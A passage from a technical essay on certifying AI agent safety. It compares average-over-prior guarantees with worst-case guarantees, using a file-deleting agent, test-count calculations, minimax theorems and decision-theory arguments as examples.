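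When harm comes in degrees, such as the share of files lost, the losses in individual runs can give a tighter limit on the worst group's average loss than the overall average does. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) bounds the worst group's average loss by the average of the Nα largest losses, provided every group makes up at least a fraction α of the N examples. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs, with at least 5% from each kind of system. The worst 50 runs lost 10% of files on average and the other 950 lost 1%. Then no kind of system lost more than 10% on average in those runs, whereas dividing the overall average of 1.45% by 5% gives a limit of 29%. The company doesn't need to know which run came from which kind of system. If each run either passes or fails, the two bounds agree.

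*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) also needs no list of groups. It estimates a finished model's worst average performance over all subpopulations of a given size. The tester chooses the attributes that define these subpopulations, which for the file agent could be disk size or operating system. The model could still perform worse on a smaller subpopulation.

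How failures are spread across environments also matters when customers use the agent repeatedly. Suppose each customer runs it 100 times and the average failure rate is 0.1% per run. If the rate is the same in every environment, each customer has a 9.5% chance of losing at least one file. If all the failures fall in one environment out of 100, customers there are almost certain to lose a file and the rest are safe. The average does not show this difference, just as separate tests of each step did not reveal the flawed systems in the two-step example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues.

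### The exception for a perfect average

If the average failure is exactly zero, the bound is zero in every environment with any weight. So under a prior that gives every environment some weight, an average value of 1 means a value of 1 in every environment. Bordais and Raskin prove this for each individual policy as well as for the optima.

A nearly perfect average guarantees much less about any one environment. To limit failure to 0.1% in an environment of weight 1/1,000, the developer has to show that average failure is at most one in a million. No finite number of successful tests can show that an average is exactly 1. A mathematical proof might, for instance by showing that no sequence of the agent's permitted commands can lose a file, but such a proof covers each environment directly and doesn't need a prior.

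An average can rule out failure in every environment if neither the agent nor the system behaves randomly. In each environment, the agent then either always fails or never does, so a single bad environment adds its whole weight to the average failure. If the average failure is below the smallest weight, there are no bad environments. With 100 equally weighted environments, any average below 1% is enough.

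The survey *Average-Case Complexity* presents a more surprising result of this kind, a theorem of Levin, Li and Vitányi about a special probability distribution over the inputs to a computational problem. If a fast algorithm solves a decidable problem with a small enough error rate under this distribution, then some fast algorithm solves it on every input. The distribution favors inputs with short descriptions. An algorithm's first mistake among inputs of a given length has a short description, "the first mistake at this length", so the distribution gives it enough probability that, for long inputs, this one mistake would exceed the permitted error rate. It may be impossible for testers to draw samples from the distribution.

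### When the prior is wrong

Even the average claim depends on the prior. Let b be the prior that the developer assumed and b* the true weights among customers. One way to correct the assumed average is to add the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights:

true average failure ≤ assumed average failure + ½ × Σₑ |b*(e) − b(e)|

In the worst case, the developer has put all the misplaced weight on environments where the agent never fails, when it belongs on environments where the agent always fails. Bordais and Raskin prove this inequality for a fixed policy as a step in proving that the Bayesian optimum is Lipschitz. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the general form, for the average of any score between 0 and 1.

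The other correction is to multiply. If no environment's true weight is more than R times its assumed weight, each term of the average grows by a factor of at most R, and so does the sum:

true average failure ≤ R × assumed average failure

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) derives the same factor for the error of a classifier used on a different mix of inputs from the one it was trained on.

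Suppose that 15% of the company's customers have no backup, instead of the assumed 5%, and the other two kinds stay in the same proportion to each other. The total variation distance is 0.10, and adding it to A's assumed average failure of 1.32% gives a limit of about 11.3%. The largest ratio of true to assumed weight is 3, and multiplying by it gives a limit of about 4.0%. The true figure is 3.3%. Multiplying gives a much tighter limit here, but adding gives a tighter one when the developer has badly underestimated something very rare. If one kind of system has an assumed weight of 0.001% and a true weight of 0.1%, the ratio is 100 and multiplying gives a useless limit of over 100%, while the total variation distance adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

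For very safe agents, the additive correction is usually too large to be useful. If the company estimates the 5% share from a random sample of 500 customers, the standard error is about one percentage point, which is ten times the failure rate allowed by a 0.1% guarantee. With a multiplicative correction, an error of two points, from 5% to 7%, would raise the guaranteed limit by a factor of only 1.4.

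Neither correction helps with an environment that has no prior weight. The agent could fail there every time without any effect on the assumed average, and the ratio of true to assumed weight is infinite. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) therefore puts such cases in a separate term, and its algorithm relies on that term being small. Applied to the file agent, if R is the largest ratio among the environments that do have prior weight, and η is the true weight of those that don't:

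true average failure ≤ R × assumed average failure + η

Suppose that 2% of customers have the mirrored backup that copies every deletion at once, and that the company never thought of it. The limit on the average failure rate then rises by two percentage points, but there is no limit on the failure rate for those customers.

Developers can allow for a wrong prior in advance. *PAC-Bayes Control* did this for a robot that trained mostly among small obstacles but then had to move among obstacles of the full range of sizes. With 5,000 training environments, the method still guaranteed an expected success rate of 80.3%. Such a guarantee requires some idea of how far the deployment environments can differ from the training ones, which developers of language models often lack. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity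 score, the test prompts averaged about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests match real attacks.

### What the tests cost

Suppose the developer draws n environments independently from the prior, runs the agent once in each, and sees no failures. If the true average failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1%, the developer needs 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 2,995 tests. A 1% claim takes 299. (The 95% is not the probability that this agent is safe, which would require a further prior.) The calculation doesn't use any information about the agent's inner workings. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to learned policies for a simulated four-legged robot, where about 45 episodes without a failure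 support a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

A claim about every environment requires far more testing. The developer can run 2,995 tests without a failure in each environment, or keep drawing environments from the prior until the average bound ε is low enough that ε/b(e) is at most 0.1% for every environment e.

| Claim at 95% confidence, with no failures | Tests drawn from the prior | Separate tests in each environment |
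|---|---|---|
| Average failure at most 0.1% | 2,995 | not needed |
| Failure at most 0.1% in each of 100 equally weighted environments | about 299,600 | 299,500 |
| Failure at most 0.1% in each of the file agent's three environments | about 59,900 | 8,985 |

When the weights are unequal, testing each system separately takes fewer runs than drawing systems from the prior, because most draws are common systems and only one in twenty is a system without a backup. The two methods take almost the same number of runs when the weights are equal.

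The 2,995 tests behind the average claim amount to about 30 runs in each of 100 environments. Thirty runs without a failure in one environment support an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate there. This is close to the 10% limit found by dividing the 0.1% limit on the average by the environment's weight.

These counts assume that each test uses a newly drawn environment. If the company instead sets up 120 systems and runs the agent 25 times on each, failures on the same system will tend to occur together, so the 3,000 runs will provide less information than 3,000 independent runs would. Kaur uses a standard correction for test prompts that come in families, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 runs per system and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 runs are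 equivalent to about 880 independent ones.

A safe agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent with an average failure of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. The developer can plan to tolerate one failure, but then needs about 4,740 tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing the number of tests to control both wrong passes and wrong rejections. By a standard calculation, an agent at half the limit needs about 20,000 tests to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence.

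Current test suites are too small to support even the claim in the table that needs the fewest tests. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them supports an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate.

### Why a pass in every environment needs no correction

Suppose an agent is tested in 100 environments, and each test has a 5% risk of a wrong pass. If the agent were slightly too dangerous in all 100 environments and the tests were independent, at least one wrong pass would be almost certain (99.4%). The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. Each environment would then need about 7,600 clean runs instead of 2,995.

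A developer who certifies the agent only if it passes everywhere can skip this correction. Suppose the agent is too dangerous in some environment, say number 37. It can get the certificate only by passing there, which has a probability of at most 5%. Having to pass the other 99 tests as well can't raise that probability. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric, which has to be strong, colorfast and fire-resistant. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent.

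The developer cannot go further and relax the individual tests without raising the risk of a false certificate. With two environments, a 22% risk of a wrong pass in each would give a combined risk of about 5% if the agent were too dangerous in both. But if it is too dangerous in only one and perfect in the other, it gets a false certificate 22% of the time. Berger identified this as the hardest case to catch, where one parameter just misses its standard and all the others are very good. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator (FDA) rejects a similar relaxation for drugs that have to work on two measures of a disease.

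Requiring a pass in every environment makes good agents more likely to be rejected. The FDA gives the example of two independent measures, each with an 80% chance of success, where the chance of succeeding on both is 64%. With 100 environments, an agent that fails once in a million runs in every environment, a thousand times better than the limit, has only a 74% chance of getting through all 299,500 tests without a failure. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves that a tester who requires a pass on every test has to adjust only for these wrong rejections, by making each test more likely to pass a good product. For the agent, that means more runs in each environment and a test plan that allows a few failures.

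*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains the rule by counting opportunities for error. A tester who needs every result to be positive has only one opportunity to reach a false conclusion. If the developer tests in 100 environments and then sells the agent only for those where it passed, each environment is a separate opportunity for a wrong pass. A 95% guarantee for the whole list of approved environments therefore needs the correction, which requires 7,600 clean runs in each environment.

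## Where the equality fails for learned policies

The proof of the equality requires a finite list of environments, each fixed during a run, and an agent that can randomize and remembers everything it has seen and done. A neural network that a company trains once and copies to every customer may not meet these conditions. The easy half of the proof requires none of them, so when the equality fails, the figure a developer gets by averaging is always too high.

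### Policies that cannot randomize

In Raskin's one-move problem, action *a* succeeds only in environment 1 and action *b* only in environment 2. A deterministic agent must choose one, so its worst-case value is 0, while the lowest Bayesian optimum is 1/2.

Ruling out randomization lowers only the worst-case side of the equality because, as Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, some deterministic policy is optimal under any given prior. The gap between the two sides therefore equals the amount randomizing would add to the guarantee. In the unequal card game this amount is modest, since the best deterministic policy guarantees 0.6 and the best randomized one guarantees 15/23, or about 0.652.

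In other problems the gap is very large. Suppose there are 100 environments and 100 actions, and action number k fails only in environment k. Every deterministic policy has a worst-case value of 0. An agent that picks an action uniformly at random succeeds with probability 0.99 in every environment, which is also the lowest Bayesian optimum. A developer who applied the theorem to a deterministic agent would promise customers 99% safety, but the agent would fail every time for customers in one of the environments.

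Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, found the same problem in a model of robots whose commands are disturbed on the way to the motors. In their simplest example, the agent picks a number x between −1 and 1, an opponent picks y from the same range, and the robot carries out (1 − α)x + αy. The reward is the square of the result, which is ((x + y)/2)² when α = 1/2.

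Each y can be treated as an environment. For any fixed x, the environment y = −x reduces the agent's reward to 0. If the agent knows y first, it can pick 1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as y, and earn at least 1/4. No prior over y brings the Bayesian optimum below 1/4. The two sides of the equality are therefore 0 and 1/4 for deterministic agents. An agent that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 earns (1 + y²)/4 on average, which is at least 1/4 in every environment, so randomizing closes the gap. A weaker disturbance reduces the reward less, and with α = 0.1 the two sides are 0.64 and 0.81 for deterministic agents.

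In another model from the same paper, the best deterministic policy does as well as the best randomized one. With probability α, the opponent's action replaces the agent's, and otherwise the agent's action goes through unchanged. The opponent's choice therefore doesn't affect which of the agent's actions is best.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proved that no constant factor limits the loss from determinism. They wanted to replace a policy already in use with one that is guaranteed to do better under every plausible model of the system. Their example has two models and two candidate actions:

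| | Reward under model 1 | Reward under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in use | 2 | 1 |
| First action | 3 | 1 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 |

Each action improves on the current policy by 1 under one model and by 0 under the other. A deterministic replacement therefore guarantees an improvement of 0, while choosing between the two actions by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2. No constant multiple of the deterministic guarantee matches the randomized one. This result depends on scoring policies by their improvement over the current policy. If they are scored by worst-case reward instead, always choosing the second action guarantees 2, and no randomized policy does better.

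### Random choices in training and in each run

Language models usually randomize by drawing each word from a probability distribution, although operators can switch this off. Training also involves chance, for instance in the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. These two kinds of randomness protect customers very differently.

Suppose training on Raskin's problem produces "always play *a*" or "always play *b*" with equal probability. The company trains one model and gives every customer a copy. Before training, each customer has an even chance of getting a safe agent. If the trained model always plays *a*, every run in environment 2 fails. A certificate applies to the policy that customers receive, and this policy has a worst-case value of 0.

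If the customers are split evenly between the environments, about half of all runs fail whether the company ships this model or one that tosses a coin in each run. But with the coin-tossing model each customer can expect half of their runs to succeed, while with the copied model half the customers never have a successful run.

The company could instead train both models and draw one at random at the start of every run. This is a mixed policy in the sense of the proof, and it has a worst-case value of 1/2. Drawing once per customer is not enough, because a customer who gets the wrong model keeps it for every run.

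Randomness in each run matters even more if somebody chooses the environment on purpose, for example by planting files for the agent to find. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that an opponent who sees the policy before moving needs no prior and can pick the worst environment. An attacker who can test a copy of a deterministic model can do this by seeing that the model plays *a* and then setting up environment 2.

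An agent that tosses a coin in each run keeps its guarantee of 1/2 against this attacker, because a worst-case value already allows for an opponent who knows the policy's probabilities. The agent loses the guarantee if the attacker learns the result of the toss in time to change the environment, which could happen if the agent uses a predictable random seed. An attacker who can start many runs doesn't need to predict the toss, because the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten runs without a failure.

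### An endless list of environments

Suppose an agent must decide how many days, m, to keep a deleted file before erasing it for good. In environment n, where n can be any positive whole number, a customer asks for the file back after n days. The run is safe if m is at least n.

As in the earlier example of an agent that has to stop at some point, every policy's value falls towards 0 further along the list of environments, so its worst-case value is 0. But under a prior with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, keeping files for ten days is safe with probability 1,023/1,024. Under any prior, keeping files for long enough brings the average value as close to 1 as desired. The Bayesian optimum is therefore 1 for every prior, while the worst-case optimum is 0, which is the largest possible gap.

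This assumes that priors are *countably additive*, meaning that the weight of an infinite list of environments is the sum of their weights. Dropping this requirement restores the equality, because it allows a "prior" that gives each environment a weight of 0 and the whole list a weight of 1. Every policy averages 0 under such a prior, but nobody could draw test environments from it.

A limit on n also restores the equality. If no customer waits more than 365 days, the agent can keep every file for 365 days, and both sides equal 1. The guarantee then depends entirely on the limit being correct.

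The equality can hold even with infinitely many environments. In Tessler and colleagues' example, the disturbances form a continuous range, and randomizing still closes the gap. More general minimax theorems cover such ranges if they include their end points and each policy's value changes continuously with the environment. Long-run goals can violate this continuity condition. For example, if an agent has to keep walking forever and slips off the track with probability p at each step, its value is 1 when p is 0 and 0 for any positive p.

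A very broad list can also make the equality true but useless. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that an unrestricted worst-case prior could put all its weight on an environment where every reward is zero. Both sides of the equality are then 0, and every policy is equally good. They therefore score a policy by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of a benchmark. If the benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, the equality still holds for a finite list and a limited number of steps.

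The equality fails if regret is measured against the Bayesian optimum, which is the best result for an agent that knows the prior but not the environment. In Raskin's problem, a developer who learns the prior before choosing a policy can match this benchmark and have a regret of 0. But any policy chosen before the prior is known, even a randomized one, has a regret of at least 1/2 under some prior. The proof of the equality doesn't apply because this kind of regret is not a weighted average of one score per environment.

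### Agents with limited memory

Suppose an agent has to delete the spare copy of a file in one folder and then in a second. In environment 1 the spare is the older copy in both folders, and in environment 2 it is the newer copy. Deleting the wrong copy loses the file. The agent can see which folder it is in but doesn't remember which copy it deleted in the first one.

Let p and q be the probabilities that it deletes the older copy in the first and second folders. Its values are:

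- Environment 1: pq
- Environment 2: (1 − p)(1 − q)

The lower of these is highest when p and q are both 1/2, so the worst-case optimum is 1/4. The Bayesian optimum is at least 1/2 under any prior, because the agent can always delete the kind of copy more likely to be the spare. The two sides of the equality are therefore 1/4 and 1/2, even though the agent can randomize and there are only two environments.

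One bit of memory closes the gap, because the agent can toss a coin in the first folder and repeat its choice in the second, which is safe with probability 1/2 in both environments. Without memory, no single policy can reproduce a mixture of "always delete the older copy" and "always delete the newer copy", and the last step of the proof requires replacing such a mixture with a single policy. A language-model agent could have the same problem if it can no longer read the record of its first deletion, as could a network too small to represent the mixture. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't help, since it doesn't generally average their behavior.

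No fixed amount of memory is enough for every problem. In another of Raskin's examples, the agent repeats an action whose results occur with different frequencies in the two environments. At a random moment, the system moves the agent to a state where it must choose one of two final actions, and the right one depends on the environment. The best choice depends on the results so far, whose number has no limit. An agent with a fixed number of memory states eventually has to treat some different records of results as the same.

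The loss can shrink quickly as memory grows. Raskin uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. In the card game with repeated draws, it implies that a player who guesses the card seen more often after n draws is wrong with probability at most 2e^(−n/18), which is at most 1% after 96 draws and 0.01% after 179. In multi-environment MDPs with parity goals, policies with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the worst-case optimum. A particular learned policy may still fall short if its memory is too small for the task.

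### Environments that change during a run

The theorem covers one hidden choice of environment, made before the run. Suppose an adversary in the card game can instead swap the deck at every step, including just before the guess. Earlier draws then give no information about the deck in place at the guess, and the best guarantee is 1/2, which a coin toss achieves. For priors over the two fixed decks, the Bayesian optimum with unlimited draws is still 1. A developer who averaged over fixed environments would therefore greatly overestimate the guarantee.

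The theorem applies again if each possible sequence of decks counts as an environment. For ten draws and a guess, this means 2¹¹ = 2,048 environments instead of two, and both sides of the equality are 1/2.

Researchers describe what such an adversary may do in terms of *rectangularity*. A set of models is rectangular if it splits into parts that the adversary can choose separately, with every combination of choices allowed. As Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, explain, in an (s,a)-rectangular set there is a separate choice for each pair of a state and an action. In an s-rectangular set there is one choice for each state, so the results of different actions in the same state remain linked. In the card game, the difference is large:

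| What the adversary chooses | Best guarantee with unlimited draws |
|---|---|
| One deck for the whole run | as close to 1 as desired |
| A deck for each state (s-rectangular) | 1/2 |
| A deck for each state and action ((s,a)-rectangular) | 0 |

In the last row, the adversary can make both possible guesses wrong at once, although no single deck does this.

Rectangular sets are popular because an algorithm can find the worst case one state at a time, but they also contain combinations that no customer has. Suppose a run passes through two folders. In each of the two listed environments, a different folder is fragile, meaning the agent loses a file there 10% of the time, and the other is safe. The agent's value is 0.90 in both environments. The smallest rectangular set that contains both also contains an environment where both folders are fragile, and the agent's value there is 0.81.

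Goyal and Grand-Clement proved a minimax equality for a class of models that can avoid some of this pessimism. Their *r-rectangular* models have r *factors*, each a probability distribution over next states. The transition probabilities for each state and action are a known, fixed mix of these factors, and the adversary chooses each factor from a separate set. One factor can affect many states, as the reliability of a backup server might affect the result of every deletion.

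In these models, the agent's best worst-case reward equals the most it could earn if the adversary had to choose a single model and announce it in advance. The adversary doesn't need a prior over models, and the agent doesn't need randomness or memory, because some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. An action only determines how much of each factor to use, and making one factor worse never makes another better, so the agent has no reason to hedge between models.

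This is a strong result for deterministic agents, but it requires finite sets of states and actions, known mixing weights, and factors that vary independently. It also assumes that later rewards count for less, which suits profits better than a permanent loss. Raskin's two-action problem cannot be r-rectangular, because the agent has to randomize there. The equality also holds for s-rectangular models, but the best policy may be randomized.

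### A minimax equality for neural networks

The equality can still hold for neural networks. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves it for one class of networks when only the rewards are uncertain. In the paper's main example, an attacker has altered the rewards that the agent sees in training. The agent knows how the attacker operates and looks for the policy with the best long-run average reward under the worst set of original rewards that fits the evidence. The best guarantee is the same whether the network's weights or the original rewards are fixed first. Averaging over a prior on the rewards would add nothing here, since it has the same effect as using one averaged set of rewards.

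The networks in this class cannot be mixed by averaging their weights, so the proof uses a path instead. Zeng and colleagues show that any two policies can be joined by a continuous series of policies, each of which earns at least as much as the worse of the two. The same path works for every possible set of rewards. At each state, a policy on the path mixes the action probabilities of the two original policies, weighting each by how often it visits that state:

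π(a | s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)]

Here μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in state s, and α runs from 0 to 1. This mixture needs no memory because the transitions between states don't depend on the rewards. In the folder example, the transitions differ between environments, so the result doesn't cover it.

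The theorem also assumes that the system keeps returning to every state under every policy. This assumption fails when harm is irreversible, because an agent can never leave the state "a file is permanently lost". The theorem therefore cannot be used to certify that the file agent is safe.

The network must have an invertible activation function, such as leaky ReLU rather than ordinary ReLU. Its first layer must have at least twice as many units as the system has states, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. If 20 yes-or-no questions describe the file agent's situation, as in Baheri and Wei's approach, there are about a million states and the first layer needs over two million units. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are impractical when there are many states.

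### Duality under a safety constraint

Developers often train an agent to maximize reward while keeping a separate safety score above a threshold. A common method is to turn the constraint into a penalty by subtracting λ times any shortfall in safety from the reward. The training algorithm adjusts λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, as it runs. *Strong duality* means that the best reward under the constraint equals the lowest value, over all λ, of the best penalized reward.

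Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the equality can fail when both scores are worst-case scores. In their example (the labels are added here), an agent is either working or being checked. While working, it can carry on or request a check. A request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after a check the agent goes back to work. Each step of work earns 1 unit of reward, and each step of checking earns 1 unit of safety. Every step counts half as much as the one before.

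Suppose the worst-case safety score must be at least 0.1. By the paper's formulas, the best policy requests a check about 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. The penalty method's limit is 1.755, so there is a gap. (The paper itself gives a gap of 21/22, but for a safety threshold of 1, which no policy can meet because the highest worst-case safety score in the example is 2/9.)

This is not a counterexample to the theorem of Bordais and Raskin, whose duality swaps the order of choosing a policy and a prior over environments. The duality in Ma and colleagues' work swaps the order of choosing a policy and a weight on safety, so either duality can hold while the other fails. In Ma and colleagues' work, the worst environment has already been picked separately for reward and for safety. Requests succeed most often in the worst case for reward and least often in the worst case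 for safety.

Memory makes the difference in this example too. Ma and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state. Suppose the agent instead chooses at random, at the start of each run, whether to request a check at every opportunity (with probability 0.45) or never. Its worst-case safety score is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, and its worst-case reward is 0.45 × 1.455 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.755, which closes the gap.

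If an agent cannot make and remember such a choice, tuning a penalty may not lead to the best safe policy. Ma and colleagues stress that the gap doesn't prove that penalty methods fail, but they propose a training algorithm that works on the constraint directly, without multipliers.

### Training error

Even where the equality holds, training under the least favourable prior may produce an agent with a poor worst-case value, because a policy can be optimal for that prior without being worst-case optimal. A small error in the prior can also change the trained policy completely. In the unequal card game, the least favourable prior gives environment 1 a weight of 0.652. If the developer uses 0.64 instead, the optimal policy is to guess the card seen, which has a worst-case value of 0.6. If the developer uses 0.66, the optimal policy is to always guess card 1, which has a worst-case value of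 0. The Bayesian optimum differs by less than 0.01 between these two priors, so the developer cannot detect the drop in worst-case value from it.

The jump occurs because the Bayesian optimum has a sharp corner at its lowest point, where two very different policies are equally good. But a smooth minimum isn't safe either. Suppose there are two environments, and training sets a single number d, between −1/2 and 1/2, that determines the agent's values:

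- Environment 1: 0.75 + d − d²
- Environment 2: 0.75 − d − d²

The even prior is least favourable. The average under it is 0.75 − d², so the only optimal policy has d = 0, and this policy also has the best worst-case value, 0.75. Now suppose that training ends slightly off target:

| d | Average value, even prior | Shortfall in average | Worst-case value | Shortfall in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
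| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7499 | 0.0001 | 0.7399 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

An agent that is one percentage point short of the best average is eleven points short of the best guarantee. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first grows as the training error shrinks, and is about 100 at d = 0.01. Near the optimum, a change in d shifts safety from one environment to the other with almost no effect on the average, so training that measures only the average provides little signal for correcting the shift.

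The least favourable prior may also give some environments zero weight. In the company's choice between agents A and B, it puts all its weight on systems without backups, so a new agent trained under this prior would never encounter a system with a backup. The agent could match B's 0.960 on systems without backups and fail every time on systems with them, and its average under the prior would still be 0.960.

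The developer therefore has to measure the finished agent's value in every environment on the list, including those that had no weight in the training prior.

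## Arguments for averaging and for the worst case

A developer who has measured several agents in every environment still has to choose one. Suppose there are 100 environments and two agents, C and D. C fails in 0.1% of runs in every environment. D fails in 5% of runs in one environment and never fails in the other 99. If the environments are weighted equally, D has the lower average failure rate (0.05% against 0.1%), but C has the lower worst-case failure rate (0.1% against 5%).

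If environment 100 has weight w, D's average failure rate is 5% × w, so C has the lower average when w is above 2%. A developer who estimates w at 1% would therefore still be correct that D has the lower average if the right value were anything below 2%. Supporters of averaging and of the worst case disagree about whether anyone can justify an estimate like 1%, and whether it should decide the choice between C and D.

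### Consistent choices and priors

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, argued that a person whose choices are consistent acts as if they had a prior, even if they have never written one down. He imagines someone holding a brown egg and a white egg, who will win a dollar for correctly naming one that is good. If they name the brown egg, it is more probable to them that the brown one is good. Comparing bets on the egg with bets on a coin they believe to be fair puts numbers on that probability. If they would rather bet on the brown egg than on heads, but would rather bet on getting at least one head in two tosses than on the egg, their probability for the egg lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Comparisons with longer series of tosses narrow the range.

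Savage's postulates require all such comparisons to be consistent with one another. The central idea is the *sure-thing principle*. If the company would prefer agent C whether it learned that a customer has backups or that the customer has none, it should prefer C without knowing which is true. Baccelli and Hartmann show that two of Savage's formal postulates are each equivalent to a dominance condition of this kind.

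Ranking policies by worst-case value violates the principle. In Raskin's one-move problem, actions *a* and *b* both have a worst-case value of 0, so they rank equally. A coin toss between them should therefore be exactly as good as either, but its worst-case value is 1/2, so it ranks strictly higher. No prior can justify preferring the coin toss to both actions, because its average value is never higher than that of the better action.

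### Complete-class theorems

Another argument for using priors needs no assumptions about preferences between gambles. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The only reasons to use an inadmissible policy are that it is simpler or takes fewer resources. *Complete-class theorems* show that, under various conditions, every admissible policy is either optimal under some prior or a limit of policies that are.

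For a finite list of environments, the geometric argument used for the minimax theorem also proves that, for every admissible policy, there is a prior under which no policy has a higher average value. Here the boundary separates the achievable points from the points with higher values than the admissible policy in every environment, which no policy reaches. The boundary determines the prior.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) reviews the theorems for infinite lists of environments, where some admissible policies are optimal under no prior. Wald therefore introduced a wider class, now called *extended Bayes*. For any tolerance, however small, there is a prior under which such a policy comes within that tolerance of the Bayesian optimum. Under suitable conditions, every admissible policy is also a limit of policies that are optimal under priors on finitely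 many environments.

Savage thought that the study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably to the recognition of personal probabilities", though he added that this was not mathematically conclusive. By the theorems, every sensible policy is optimal for some prior, but nobody need believe that prior. Of the two agents, C is optimal when w is at least 2%, and D when w is at most 2%. Both are admissible, so the theorems can't be used to choose between them.

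They do expose a weakness in the worst-case score. An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs in environment 100 and never elsewhere is plainly better than C, yet both have the same worst-case value. The developer can fix this by using an average to break ties. Savage used a theorem of Wald's to prove that in finite problems at least one policy with the best guarantee is admissible.

### Can an implausible environment dictate the decision?

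Savage's more practical complaint was that worst-case rules give too much influence to possibilities nobody takes seriously. He described a paper-napkin manufacturer who must decide how much to spend on quality control without knowing how the public will react to defects. Planning for the worst possible public reaction "would remove him from the paper-napkin business". Savage observed that manufacturers in practice used personal judgment about the public and, increasingly, worst-case methods for the product.

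The worst-case score can also make evidence worthless. In another of Savage's examples, a person watches n tosses of a coin of unknown bias and then states a probability q that the next toss will be heads. The fine is (1 − q)² for heads and q² for tails. If the true probability of heads is p, the expected fine is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is unavoidable and is largest for a fair coin. To minimize the highest expected fine, the person must always state 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row.

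Savage considered this a good objection to minimizing the worst fine but not to minimizing the worst *regret*, here the fine minus its unavoidable part. The rule that minimizes the worst expected regret does use the tosses. Its expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²), or about 0.002 after 100 tosses, while always stating 1/2 can have an expected regret as high as 0.25.

But even with this rule, one narrow range of possibilities determines the answer. The rule moves the observed frequency towards 1/2 by a fraction 1/(1 + √n) of the distance. For an agent that failed 100 times in 100,000 runs, it estimates a failure rate of 0.26%, instead of the observed 0.10%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the rule's mean squared error is about 250 times that of the observed frequency. Its error is about 0.6% smaller if the true rate is exactly 1/2, and it has no advantage if the true rate is more than 0.04 from 1/2,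 which is too small a benefit to justify using it to test a commercial agent.

Defenders of the worst case reply that the fault is in the list of failure rates, which should exclude any that the tester has already ruled out. This is a fair answer, but it requires someone to judge which rates are plausible. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, add that such judgments are sometimes easy because the rules of a problem make certain events impossible. They also think that critics exaggerate the pessimism of worst-case rules. In the Monty Hall game, for example, a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door and lets the contestant switch doors. The best worst-case policy is to switch, which is also the usual advice, and it requires no assumption about how the host chooses between two losing doors.

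### When there is no basis for a prior

Wald recommended worst-case rules for problems where a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". A developer entering a new market may be in this position. The bird experts in Bovy and colleagues' example were also in it, because they could not agree on a model.

Savage answers that the person with the eggs has no frequencies either and can still bet. But people don't always bet as if they had a prior. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. To match this preference, a prior for the second urn would have to give red and black each a probability below 1/2, which is impossible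 because the two must add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that such choices can follow a consistent rule. Four of their axioms are standard. Preferences form a complete ranking, they have no sudden jumps, an option that is at least as good in every environment ranks at least as high, and the person is not indifferent between everything. The other two differ from the Bayesian axioms:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if two options are equally good, choosing between them at random is at least as good as either.
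- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two options with the same riskless option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

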